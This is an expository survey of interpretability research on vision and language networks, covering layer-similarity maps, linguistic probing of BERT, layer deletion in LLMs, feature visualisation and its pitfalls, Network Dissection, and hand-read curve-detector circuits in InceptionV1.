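Some of the difference comes from attention. For each attention head, Raghu and colleagues measured the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others attended across the whole image, while in the highest layers all heads were global. The early ResNet layers were most similar to the output of the local heads, and the similarity fell steadily as attention distance increased. When the researchers trained the large transformers on ImageNet alone, the early layers did not learn to attend locally,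 and the models performed much worse. So with enough data, a transformer learns some of the locality that is built into convolution. This is some evidence for a learned progression from small to large scales, though not a strict one, since the first layer already has global heads.

Much of the uniformity in the maps of vision transformers comes from skip connections, which carry earlier content forward. Raghu and colleagues tested this by training transformers without the skip connections in one chosen block. The layers before that block then had very little similarity to the layers after it, and performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle. Uniform maps therefore don't necessarily mean that most layers do very little.

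Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how much similarity between layers the residual stream produces by itself. If each layer adds an update of the same size, unrelated to all the others, the state after layer 24 is the state after layer 12 plus twelve new updates. Under these assumptions, the CKA between the states after layers i and j, with i the earlier, is i/j. That gives 0.5 for layers 12 and 24, and 0.96 for layers 23 and 24, even though the layers' updates are unrelated.

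Gahtan and colleagues also condense the similarity map into one number, the effective depth. It equals the number of layers L if all states are unrelated, and 1 if all are the same. If the layers' updates are unrelated, it is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured fell 20 to 44% below this value, largely because real updates are correlated. They warn against concluding that the models leave most of their layers unused. They measured only language models, but the arithmetic should also apply to the residual stream of a vision transformer.

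In the 2021 study, Raghu and colleagues found that each patch token in the last layers of a standard vision transformer still mostly reflects its own place in the image, and that probes on single patch tokens classify the image poorly. They also trained transformers to classify from the average of all patch tokens instead of from the class token. In those models, a single token from the highest layer worked about as well as all the tokens together. Probe results from late layers therefore depend partly on which tokens the model was trained to classify from.

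### Vision transformers trained without labels

The 2021 study dealt with networks trained to predict labels. Many later vision transformers learn from images alone. DINO and MoCo learn to give matching representations to altered versions of the same picture, while MAE learns to fill in hidden patches. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compares the last layers of several such models using CKA. The last layers of DINO and MoCo were very similar, and MAE's was quite similar to both, despite its very different training. The patch tokens of two models trained with labels or captions had little in common.

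The higher layers seem to depend more on the training method than the lower layers. *Objectives Matter* (2023) reports that after fine-tuning, the attention layers of MAE and MoCo-v3 corresponded well at similar depths in the early and middle parts of the network. One set of MLP activations became more alike in those parts and less alike in the later layers. *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) also reports that the two methods differed in the higher layers of small vision transformers. It cautions that similarity to a network trained with labels does not directly show how well a model will do on other tasks. The difference in the higher layers fits an earlier finding by Raghu and colleagues that the lower layers came close to their final form with 3% of the training data, while the higher layers needed far more.

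*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the layers of many vision transformers are less uniform than earlier work suggested, with similarity maps that divide into a few contiguous phases. To test whether the layers in a phase do similar work, the researchers built a substitute for DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, that replaces each phase with one block run repeatedly. The substitute recovered 96% of DINOv2's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet with two different blocks and 98% with three. *Loop to Look Better* (2026) uses the same kind of map to choose which layers of a vision-language model to repeat. It keeps the repeated layers within one phase, arguing that a longer stretch would mix stages such as processing local appearance and integrating meaning.

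Repeating a block within a phase can build new levels of features as well as refine existing ones, so new levels need not appear only at the boundaries between phases. Computing parity pairwise, for example, uses the same operation at every level. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) uses a transformer with only one block, applied repeatedly. Since the weights are the same at every step, any difference between early and late steps must come from the changing state. The number of distinct blocks is therefore a poor guide to how many levels a network builds.

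### The order of linguistic information

BERT is a transformer trained partly by predicting missing words in 3.3 billion words of English. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed it for eight kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, phrases, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software handled many of these in successive steps. The researchers froze BERT and gave a small classifier only the vectors for the words being labeled, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

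They located each kind of information in two ways. In one, the classifier takes a weighted average of all the layers as input and learns the weights, which show which layers are most useful. In the other, they add one layer at a time and record the gain in score. If a classifier scores 80 without any layers of BERT, 88 with one layer, 92 with two and no higher after that, the average layer, weighted by gain, is (1 × 8 + 2 × 4)/12, or about 1.3.

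Both measures gave the same overall order, with parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Each kind of information also appeared at about the same relative depth in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. We would expect this order if the network composes features, computing a word's part of speech and then using it to compute the word's role in the sentence.

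However, the order is weaker evidence than it looks. In the 24-layer version, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were highest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a classifier can guess from shallow statistics. A task with more hard cases would then appear later on average, even if the network worked on all the tasks in parallel.

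Individual sentences can also reverse the order, with the higher-level answer appearing before the correct lower-level one. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", one probe first labels Toronto as a place. It changes the label to an organisation, the team, only after another probe has identified Toronto as the thing being smoked.

The same arrangement does not hold everywhere. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) finds differences even among close relatives of BERT, and *A Matter of Framing* (2020) finds that the results depend on which linguistic theory supplies the labels. Tenney and colleagues note that observing a pattern does not show how the network uses it. To show that the network composes semantic roles from parts of speech, for example, someone would have to disturb the part-of-speech information and check whether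 the network then represents semantic roles less accurately.

### Removing and swapping layers

Researchers can delete a layer from a network with a residual stream without repairing the gap, because the stream carries the earlier state forward. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from several GPT-2 and Pythia language models, and also swapped neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of text, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, without retraining.

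The exceptions were at the ends of the network, where deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. In the middle, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, so a middle layer's contribution matters more than its exact place. If every layer depended on features computed by the layer just below, a swap should be very harmful, because one layer would run before its input was ready. These results are better evidence for refinement than a similarity map, because they come from changing the network.

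Lad and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer and so shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. From this and other measurements they propose four stages of inference:

| Stage | Proposed role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Early attention is mostly local; deleting the first layer is ruinous |
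| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens makes little progress |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | From about halfway, the logit lens moves towards the final output |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates no longer needed | Many units in the last layers lower the probability of particular tokens |

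The order of the stages supports a coarse form of composition, since the model has to build features before it can turn them into predictions. Within a stage, the results look more like refinement. In a test on words ending in "-ing", for example, groups of late units predicted the ending better than any single unit did. The stages are a hypothesis, and Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy. The measurements are averages over many tokens, and a particular kind of token may not fit the average pattern.

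How much a layer seems to matter depends on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that, on a general-knowledge benchmark, removing middle and deep layers did far more damage when the model had to write out its answers than when it was scored on the likelihood of the given options, a method that greatly underestimated the damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing a single layer could sharply reduce scores in mathematics and programming, while summarisation stayed largely stable. The layers that mattered most differed between models and tasks.

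This is compatible with the robustness found in 2024, because small error rates per token add up over a long output. If a damaged model agrees with the original on 95% of tokens, and the errors are independent, it has only a 0.6% chance of reproducing a 100-token solution. It could still reach the right answer in other words, but one wrong number may be enough to spoil a long calculation. So the middle layers are needed, although the models tolerate changes in their order surprisingly well.

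### Whether deeper language models build more levels

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for composition more directly, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped a layer and measured how much each later layer's updates changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates considerably. Layers in the second half had little influence on one another, though they were just as important for the current prediction. Skipping them only for the earlier tokens of a text had minimal effect on later tokens. The second half therefore seems to adjust the next-token prediction without producing intermediate results for later use.

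They also tested whether harder problems use more depth. They measured each layer's influence on later computation, then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by this influence. The average did not rise for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required more steps. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a large Qwen model from those of a smaller one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model were spreading the same computation over more layers.

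Together these results favour refinement, at least in the second half. But the last result has the same weakness as CKA. Strong directions dominate the prediction error, so a deeper model could have new but weak features that hardly affect it. Csordás and colleagues point out a similar problem with another of their measures, the cosine between a layer's update and the existing stream. They interpret a positive cosine as the layer strengthening old features and a negative cosine as the layer erasing them, but the cosine doesn't show whether the layer also writes new features. Many of the measurements also used only ten mathematics problems.

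*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same under-use of depth in Qwen 2.5 models that differed in size and training, on tasks of varying difficulty. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that these studies had defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens, so they used short family stories. If Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model should complete the story's last sentence with "daughter". The answer is always a single token, and adding relations to the chain makes the task harder.

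Using the logit lens, Curth and colleagues found that some of the larger models arrived at plausible answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference. To see when information moved between tokens, they also patched activations from one version of a story into another with a different relation. The models generally used more layers to move this information when the chains were longer. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models limited, but it counts in favour of composition, and the patching shows an effect on the output that a probe could not.

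The evidence was clearer after they fine-tuned whole models on the task, because correct answers to longer chains then emerged in later layers. But these models lost their general ability to model language and did worse on chains longer than those in training. In the earlier study, Csordás and colleagues also found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps. Transformers can evidently learn to compose results across layers, but ordinary language training seems to encourage this only weakly.

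### Groups of similar layers

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares composition with two versions of refinement. In one, each layer moves the representation a small step along a smooth path. In the other, each layer independently approximates the whole transformation, and the errors partly cancel when the residual stream adds the rough approximations.

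In a 24-layer Pythia model, the middle layers turned the residual stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Most of the exceptions that were checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the residual stream by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If deeper models only added new levels on top, their early layers should resemble the same-numbered layers of a shallow model, and the angles would not have to shrink.

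To distinguish the two kinds of refinement, Liu and colleagues worked out how the loss should fall with depth under each. If the layers are averaging, each of ℓ layers contributes an independent error of size 1/ℓ. Independent errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the total error is about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, so it scales as 1/ℓ. If the layers follow a smooth path, a fully trained network makes much smaller errors per layer, of size 1/ℓ², and the same reasoning gives a loss that scales as 1/ℓ³. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from an earlier series of language models and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which favours averaging.

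The fit doesn't rule out a smooth path. In their small artificial networks, a smooth path also produced an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete, and training was slow when the correct output was sharply peaked. They consider this less relevant to language models and add that neighbouring updates point in nearly unrelated directions, which a smooth path would not produce. This is compatible with the correlated updates that Gahtan and colleagues found, because CKA ignores rotations, so two layers can write in perpendicular directions and still group the inputs in much the same way.

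Liu and colleagues reject only the strict form of composition, in which every additional layer handles a new level of abstraction. Layers could still form groups with different functions and average their errors within each group. To illustrate this, they gave a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the landmark's name, and restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". Of the two groups of layers that stood out, the earlier appears to combine the name's tokens and retrieve what the model has stored about the landmark, and the later appears to extract the city. The effect was spread unevenly over several layers within each group. They also cite work on editing facts in language models, in which changing a group of layers worked better than changing a single layer.

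## Finding out what single units respond to

Measurements of whole layers do not show what any single unit does. To find that out, researchers usually look for inputs that activate the unit strongly, either by searching a collection of photographs or by constructing an image. Most of the well-known pictures of the edges, textures and objects that units respond to come from these two methods.

### The pictures behind the hierarchy

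In the first layer of a convolutional network, a unit's weights apply directly to pixels, so they can be displayed as a small image. Weights in higher layers apply to the outputs of other units, so Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, worked backwards from activations to pixels. They ran photographs through an eight-layer network and picked the nine strongest activations of each unit they studied. For each activation, they set all others in the layer to zero and passed the remaining value back down. Where a pooling layer had kept only the largest value in a patch, they returned that value to its recorded position. They then applied a ReLU and a reversed version of the layer's filters, and repeated these steps until they reached the pixels.

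The reconstructions show which structures in a photograph contributed to the activation. In the second layer these were corners and combinations of edges and colours, and in the third they were textures such as mesh patterns and text. The fourth layer had units for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had units for whole objects in various poses, such as keyboards and dogs. One unit in the fifth layer responded to nine seemingly unrelated patches, and the reconstructions showed that they shared the grass in the background.

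These pictures closely match the 2015 account of the hierarchy, but they partly reflect the method used to make them. The recorded positions come from one photograph, so each reconstruction resembles a piece of that photograph. Units in late layers have large receptive fields, and their reconstructions may look like whole objects partly because of the photograph rather than the unit.

Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over some photographs and recorded what changed. A unit's activity dropped when the square covered the region shown in its reconstruction, which supports the idea that the reconstructions show what units respond to. But in a photograph of a car, the most active unit in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. Knowing what the most active unit responds to may therefore do little to explain why the network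 gave its answer.

### Making an image that activates a unit

Feature visualisation constructs the image instead. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, refined it and applied it to every channel of InceptionV1. The procedure starts with an image x of random noise. The network computes the activation a of the chosen unit, usually averaged over all positions in its feature map. Backpropagation then gives the gradient ∂a/∂x, which tells how much the activation would change if each pixel value changed slightly. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

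x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η is a small step size. For a first-layer unit that is already active, the gradient at one position is just the unit's weights, so the image turns into a copy of the filter. In deeper layers the gradient depends on the current image, and the procedure needs many steps. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560.

Without further constraints, the result is usually an image full of fine noise that activates the unit strongly but that nobody can interpret. This is partly because images have so many pixels. Suppose a unit adds up the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. If the values range from 0 to 1, changing each of them by 0.01 in the favourable direction is barely visible but raises the sum by 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15. Real units are not linear, but tiny changes can add up in them too. Adversarial examples,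 which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, seem to be closely related. Pooling layers and convolutions that skip positions also create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but according to *Feature Visualization*, the cause of the noise is not fully understood.

Regularisation makes such images less likely. One method maximises a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) penalises unnatural images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. R(x) could be the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also weakens real edges. Another method shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before every step, so that a pattern survives only if it still activates the unit afterwards. The 2017 images used shifts of up to 16 pixels, followed by a second shift of up to 8, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. The optimisation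 also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies, scaled to have equal energy, instead of its pixels, which reduced fine patterns further.

A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a separate generative model can produce. These images look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell whether a detail comes from the unit or from the generative model. Some critics of object detectors suspected that units respond to patterns too fine for people to notice. If they do, strong regularisation could hide it.

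### Photographs and synthetic images together

Finding the top-activating examples is simpler than optimising an image. Researchers run a dataset through the network, sort the images by the unit's activation and look at the first few. These images are real and often show more variety than an optimised image. Researchers can also look further down the list, at images that activate the unit only moderately.

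The photographs that most activate a unit often contain other things that happen to occur with the feature it detects. A unit for birds' beaks may have top images full of grass, and a person looking at them could not tell whether it responds to the beaks or the grass. When an image is optimised to activate the unit, optimisation adds only what raises the activation or what the regulariser favours.

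One unit in *Feature Visualization* shows how the methods can correct each other. A single optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Optimising several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them, produced some images without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. The photographs that most activated the unit were broadly consistent with this description and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. The same technique produced images of cats, foxes and cars for InceptionV1's polysemantic cat and car unit.

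### Network Dissection

A person still has to look at the images and name the unit, which is slow and subjective. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this step in *Network Dissection*. They combined several collections of labelled images into one, called Broden, with more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. In most of the images, the concepts are labelled pixel by pixel.

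For each unit, the method finds a threshold that the activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the labelled image and marks the pixels above the threshold. For each concept, it then computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the marked region and the concept's region divided by the number in at least one, with both counts summed over the dataset. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

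Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 30,000, and 4,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 10,000 + 30,000 − 4,000 = 36,000, so the IoU is 4,000/36,000, or about 0.11, and the unit counts as a lamp detector. If the overlap were only 1,600 pixels, the IoU would be 1,600/38,400, or about 0.042. The unit would still count as a lamp detector, even though 84% of its marked area would lie outside lamps.

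The cutoff is low partly because the threshold is fixed. If a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 10% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05, even when every marked pixel belongs to the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The method is therefore better for comparing networks than for showing that a particular unit detects lamps.

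The most important result in *Network Dissection* for the study of units is that those in one layer matched more distinct concepts than random combinations of them did. An earlier study had found random combinations just as interpretable as single units. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier with five such layers, and rotated their activations at random. Such a rotation need not change the network's answers, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. *Feature Visualization* similarly reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units.

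Colour and texture detectors dominated AlexNet's first two layers, and more part and object detectors appeared in the fifth, as in the 2013 pictures. The mix of detectors also depended on the training task. AlexNet had more object detectors after training on scenes than after training on objects, perhaps because recognising a scene such as a kitchen requires recognising the objects in it. A version trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors.

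Raters then judged whether the automatic labels fitted the image regions that activated each unit most. The following table covers only units that had a human description which raters accepted:

| AlexNet layer | Units with an accepted description | Human labels judged to fit | Automatic labels judged to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
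| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did worst in the lowest layer, where Broden often had too few colours and textures to describe a unit. A unit scores poorly if no label covers what it responds to, even when its meaning is clear. People described one unit as responding to horizontal lines, but its automatic label was "crosswalk".

### Predicting a unit's response

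A description of a unit is more convincing if it lets people predict what the unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then had to choose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either optimised images or photographs that activated the unit to an extreme degree.

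With optimised images, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With photographs, they reached 92% and answered faster. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with optimised images and 84% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not score significantly higher on units picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones.

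Photographs may have had an advantage because the questions also used photographs. Two images that activate a unit may share a background irrelevant to the unit, and a participant could match them by that background. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) instead had participants predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation, which should favour images that isolate the cause. Accuracy was 68% with optimised images and 60% with no visualisation. Simple alternatives helped about as much, so the optimised images did not show the advantage that was supposed to justify them.

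Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the prediction task for nine models. The models included vision transformers and ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. A larger model might be easier to interpret because it has more units and less need to store features in superposition. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people about 767 randomly chosen units, and about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

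Neither larger models nor larger datasets improved the scores. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all the models, and no model's units were easier to predict than InceptionV1's. This need not conflict with Bau and colleagues' finding that newer and deeper networks had more distinct concepts, because they counted concepts per layer, and a count can rise just because a layer has more units. In one of their experiments, a modified AlexNet with three times as many units in its last convolutional layer matched many more concepts. The human test measures how predictable an average unit is, which may stay the same when a layer has more units.

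The question images in the main test were those in the dataset that activated a unit most and least strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues then chose less extreme images for two of the models. At the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to guessing with optimised images. About 13,000 of the 1.3 million images activate a unit more strongly than this, so the harder questions still used fairly strong activations. The distributions of activation had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the units behave differently at the extremes. People had evidently learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without learning much about its response to the rest.

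### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a unit's visualisation could be unrelated to its behaviour on real images. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. A classifier E outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the noisy or synthetic images that occur during feature visualisation. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

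A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

For k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8, A is 0 + 8 for a photograph and 3 + 0 for a synthetic image. So the new unit A responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. The researchers could use the same design to make every unit in the last layer display the picture of another unit, or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

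Another manipulation, which needed no classifier, exploited the fact that optimised images produce much higher activations than photographs do. The researchers added units that stay inactive until an activation exceeds the natural range. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet then had nearly identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy.

Ordinary networks are not designed to contain such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They optimised images for the output units, whose classes are known, and measured how similar the activations in each earlier layer were to those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the scores so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimised images scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, so an image optimised for "cat" activated those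 layers about as differently from a cat photograph as a photograph of another class would. Scores rose only in the last third.

Some of this difference may be harmless, since photographs of one class often share a typical background that an optimised image lacks. The test also covered only one network and one visualisation method. But the middle layers are supposed to detect object parts, so a faithful image of a cat should activate roughly the same part detectors as a photograph of one.

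They also proved limits on what a visualisation can guarantee. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those two values are. Guessing that every other image's activation is the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of using the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error.

A case with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, shows why. One unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both units reach their minimum of 0 when both pixels are black and their maximum of 1 when both are white, so their visualisations are identical. But when only the first pixel is white, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1. The result concerns the worst case, and people did predict real units better than chance. It means that trusting a visualisation requires further knowledge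 about the network.

### Combining several tests

Users of feature visualisation had already warned against relying on it alone. *Feature Visualization* calls it a building block that needs additional tools. Olah and colleagues study the curve detectors in InceptionV1 with feature visualisation and six other tests, some of which use the weights. They argue that an optimised image shows what can cause a unit to respond, while photographs show how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else. Checking photographs would expose the doughnut circuit, because those that activate the unit most strongly would contain feathers.

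Looking at a unit's top-activating photographs is only a partial safeguard, because these can be manipulated too, according to work that Geirhos and colleagues cite. They recommend visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

Synthetic stimuli can fill part of the gap. To test a suspected dog-head detector, a researcher can render a 3D model of a dog's head from many angles and record the unit's response to each. The recordings can include weak and moderate responses as well as the extremes used in the human prediction tests. Ablation or activation patching can then test whether later layers use the unit as its responses suggest. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that even their full set of tests could miss a second, rare kind of stimulus that activates the unit.

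Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that their prediction test alone would cost about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1. Detailed evidence will therefore probably remain limited to selected units unless automatic tests can replace most of the human work.

### A distribution in place of one image

Another response is to stop summarising a unit by its extremes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a feature by how it would change the distribution of natural images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x and s(x) the feature's activation. Among all distributions with a chosen average activation, they take the one closest to p, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The solution is

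q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where β sets how strongly activation counts and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose 90% of images have activation 0, 9% have activation 1 and 1% have activation 2. If β is chosen so that each step in activation multiplies an image's weight by ten, the total weights of the three groups become 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, which are shares of about 32%, 32% and 36%. Keeping every image with an activation of at least 1 gives a similar average activation, but 90% of the images kept have an activation of exactly 1. Raising the cutoff slightly would remove them all. Zhou and colleagues argue that this sensitivity to the cutoff makes collections of top images unstable.

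The new distribution also has a drawback: nearly a third of its images in this example do not activate the feature at all. The researchers sample from the distribution with a diffusion model, using the feature's activation to steer the images as they form. The diffusion model therefore determines what counts as natural, which is a problem with generative models that *Feature Visualization* described in 2017. The method may still give a better picture of ordinary responses than a few extreme images do. The researchers tested it on DINOv3, a vision transformer, using features from a transcoder (a sparse substitute for a network block) rather than single units.

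### Units in vision transformers

These methods need some changes for vision transformers. In the 2023 prediction study, Zimmermann and colleagues chose transformer units only from the MLP blocks to avoid the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary. They also tested the transformers using only photographs, because they found no generally accepted way to optimise images for transformers and considered one step of an existing method hard to justify.

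*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) presents a single procedure for visualizing what units respond to in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, including units in intermediate layers. Zhu and Cangelosi also use it to produce adversarial examples, which shows how close these images remain to feature visualizations.

*VITAL* (2025) tries to make visualisations more natural by matching an optimised image's activations in several layers to those of real photographs. It gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit, to keep grass, for example, out of the picture for a unit that responds to birds' beaks. This directly addresses the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues measured. But a method that optimises for similar activations should do well on their test, so a good score would be weaker evidence that the picture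 explains the unit.

Even top-activating photographs can be uninformative in a vision transformer, because a feature may respond to only a small part of each one. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers are often active on only a few patches of an image, and sometimes on just one, which is about 0.5% of the picture when there are 196 patches. The paper therefore shows the patches that activate a feature most, and for late layers it adds class labels and the logit lens. Its features, like those in the 2026 proposal, come from a learned dictionary. Researchers increasingly use dictionary features instead of units because so many units are polysemantic.

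## Reading circuits from the weights of convolutional networks

Researchers have to look at a network's weights to learn how it computes a unit's response, because the images that activate the unit don't show this. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) divides reverse engineering a network into two steps, first understanding all the units correctly and then understanding the weights between them. The order matters because researchers can't interpret a weight without knowing what the units it connects represent.

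Researchers have taken this furthest by hand in InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in *Zoom In*.

### Weights as small pictures

The grid of weights that connects two channels is the same for every image and every position in the image, so a person who knows what both channels respond to can print the grid as a picture and read it. In a 5×5 grid, the top left weight gives the effect of the earlier channel's activity two positions up and two to the left of the later unit. Activity there excites the later unit if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

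Many layers of InceptionV1 first combine the channels below into fewer intermediate channels with a 1×1 convolution, then apply a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution to these. To get a single grid of weights between an earlier unit and a later one, Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores a ReLU in between. Suppose an earlier unit has a weight of −1 to an intermediate channel, which has a weight of −2 to the later unit. The product is 2, which looks like excitation. But if the intermediate channel has no other input, its sum is negative, so the ReLU turns it into zero and the earlier unit has no effect. The multiplied grid is reliable only when the intermediate channels are active.

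### How InceptionV1 detects a curve

The best-studied circuit builds curve detectors, a family of ten units in an early layer called mixed3b. Each unit responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, in one range of orientations. The first layers of the network detect edges at various angles. Later units combine these edges into lines and smaller or less selective curves, which the curve detectors then combine.

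The grid of weights from an early curve detector to a full one in the same orientation contains an arc of strong positive weights, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The arc has the shape of the curve that the full detector responds to. At each point along the arc, the early detector excites the full one if it detects a curve running in the right direction there. If the early detector's orientation is slightly different, the weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that it fits better. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc.

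The negative weights can explain why the early detectors in the layer just below respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while the full detectors do not. Suppose each early detector responds at strength 1 to a curve in its own orientation and 0.3 to one in the opposite orientation. The full detector gives a weight of 1 to the early detector that shares its orientation and −1 to the opposite one. Each point on a curve in the preferred orientation then contributes 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Each point on an opposite curve contributes 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into zero. If a straight line excites both early detectors equally, their contributions cancel.

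### Seven tests

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units really detect curves. Four concern what the units respond to, and three use the weights.

| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimise an image to activate the unit | The images reliably contain curves |
| Dataset images | Look at photographs that activate the unit strongly or moderately | Strong responses come from curves in the expected orientation, moderate ones from less perfect or slightly turned curves |
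| Synthetic images | Draw curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | The unit responds only near its own orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotation | Rotate photographs that activate one unit | Its response fades and the unit for the next orientation starts to respond |
| Implementation | Read the incoming weights | They form a procedure for detecting curves |
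| Downstream use | Read the outgoing weights | Units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the curve detectors as expected |
| Hand-written weights | Set all the weights by hand, without copying the network's | The new units behave much like the originals |

In the test with dataset images, one researcher hand-sorted more than 800 photographs from all levels of one unit's activation, without seeing how strongly each had activated it. His labels separated clearly by activation level. Weighting each image by its activation, the group estimated that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activity. They attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors, since a closer look at many of the images he had labelled unrelated revealed faint curves. This is much better evidence about ordinary responses than the extreme images in the human prediction experiments, although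 it covers only one unit.

Some curves drawn in the synthetic images activated a unit 24 standard deviations above its average, but barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the response by several standard deviations. This sensitivity is a weakness that one would not expect from looking at an arc of positive weights.

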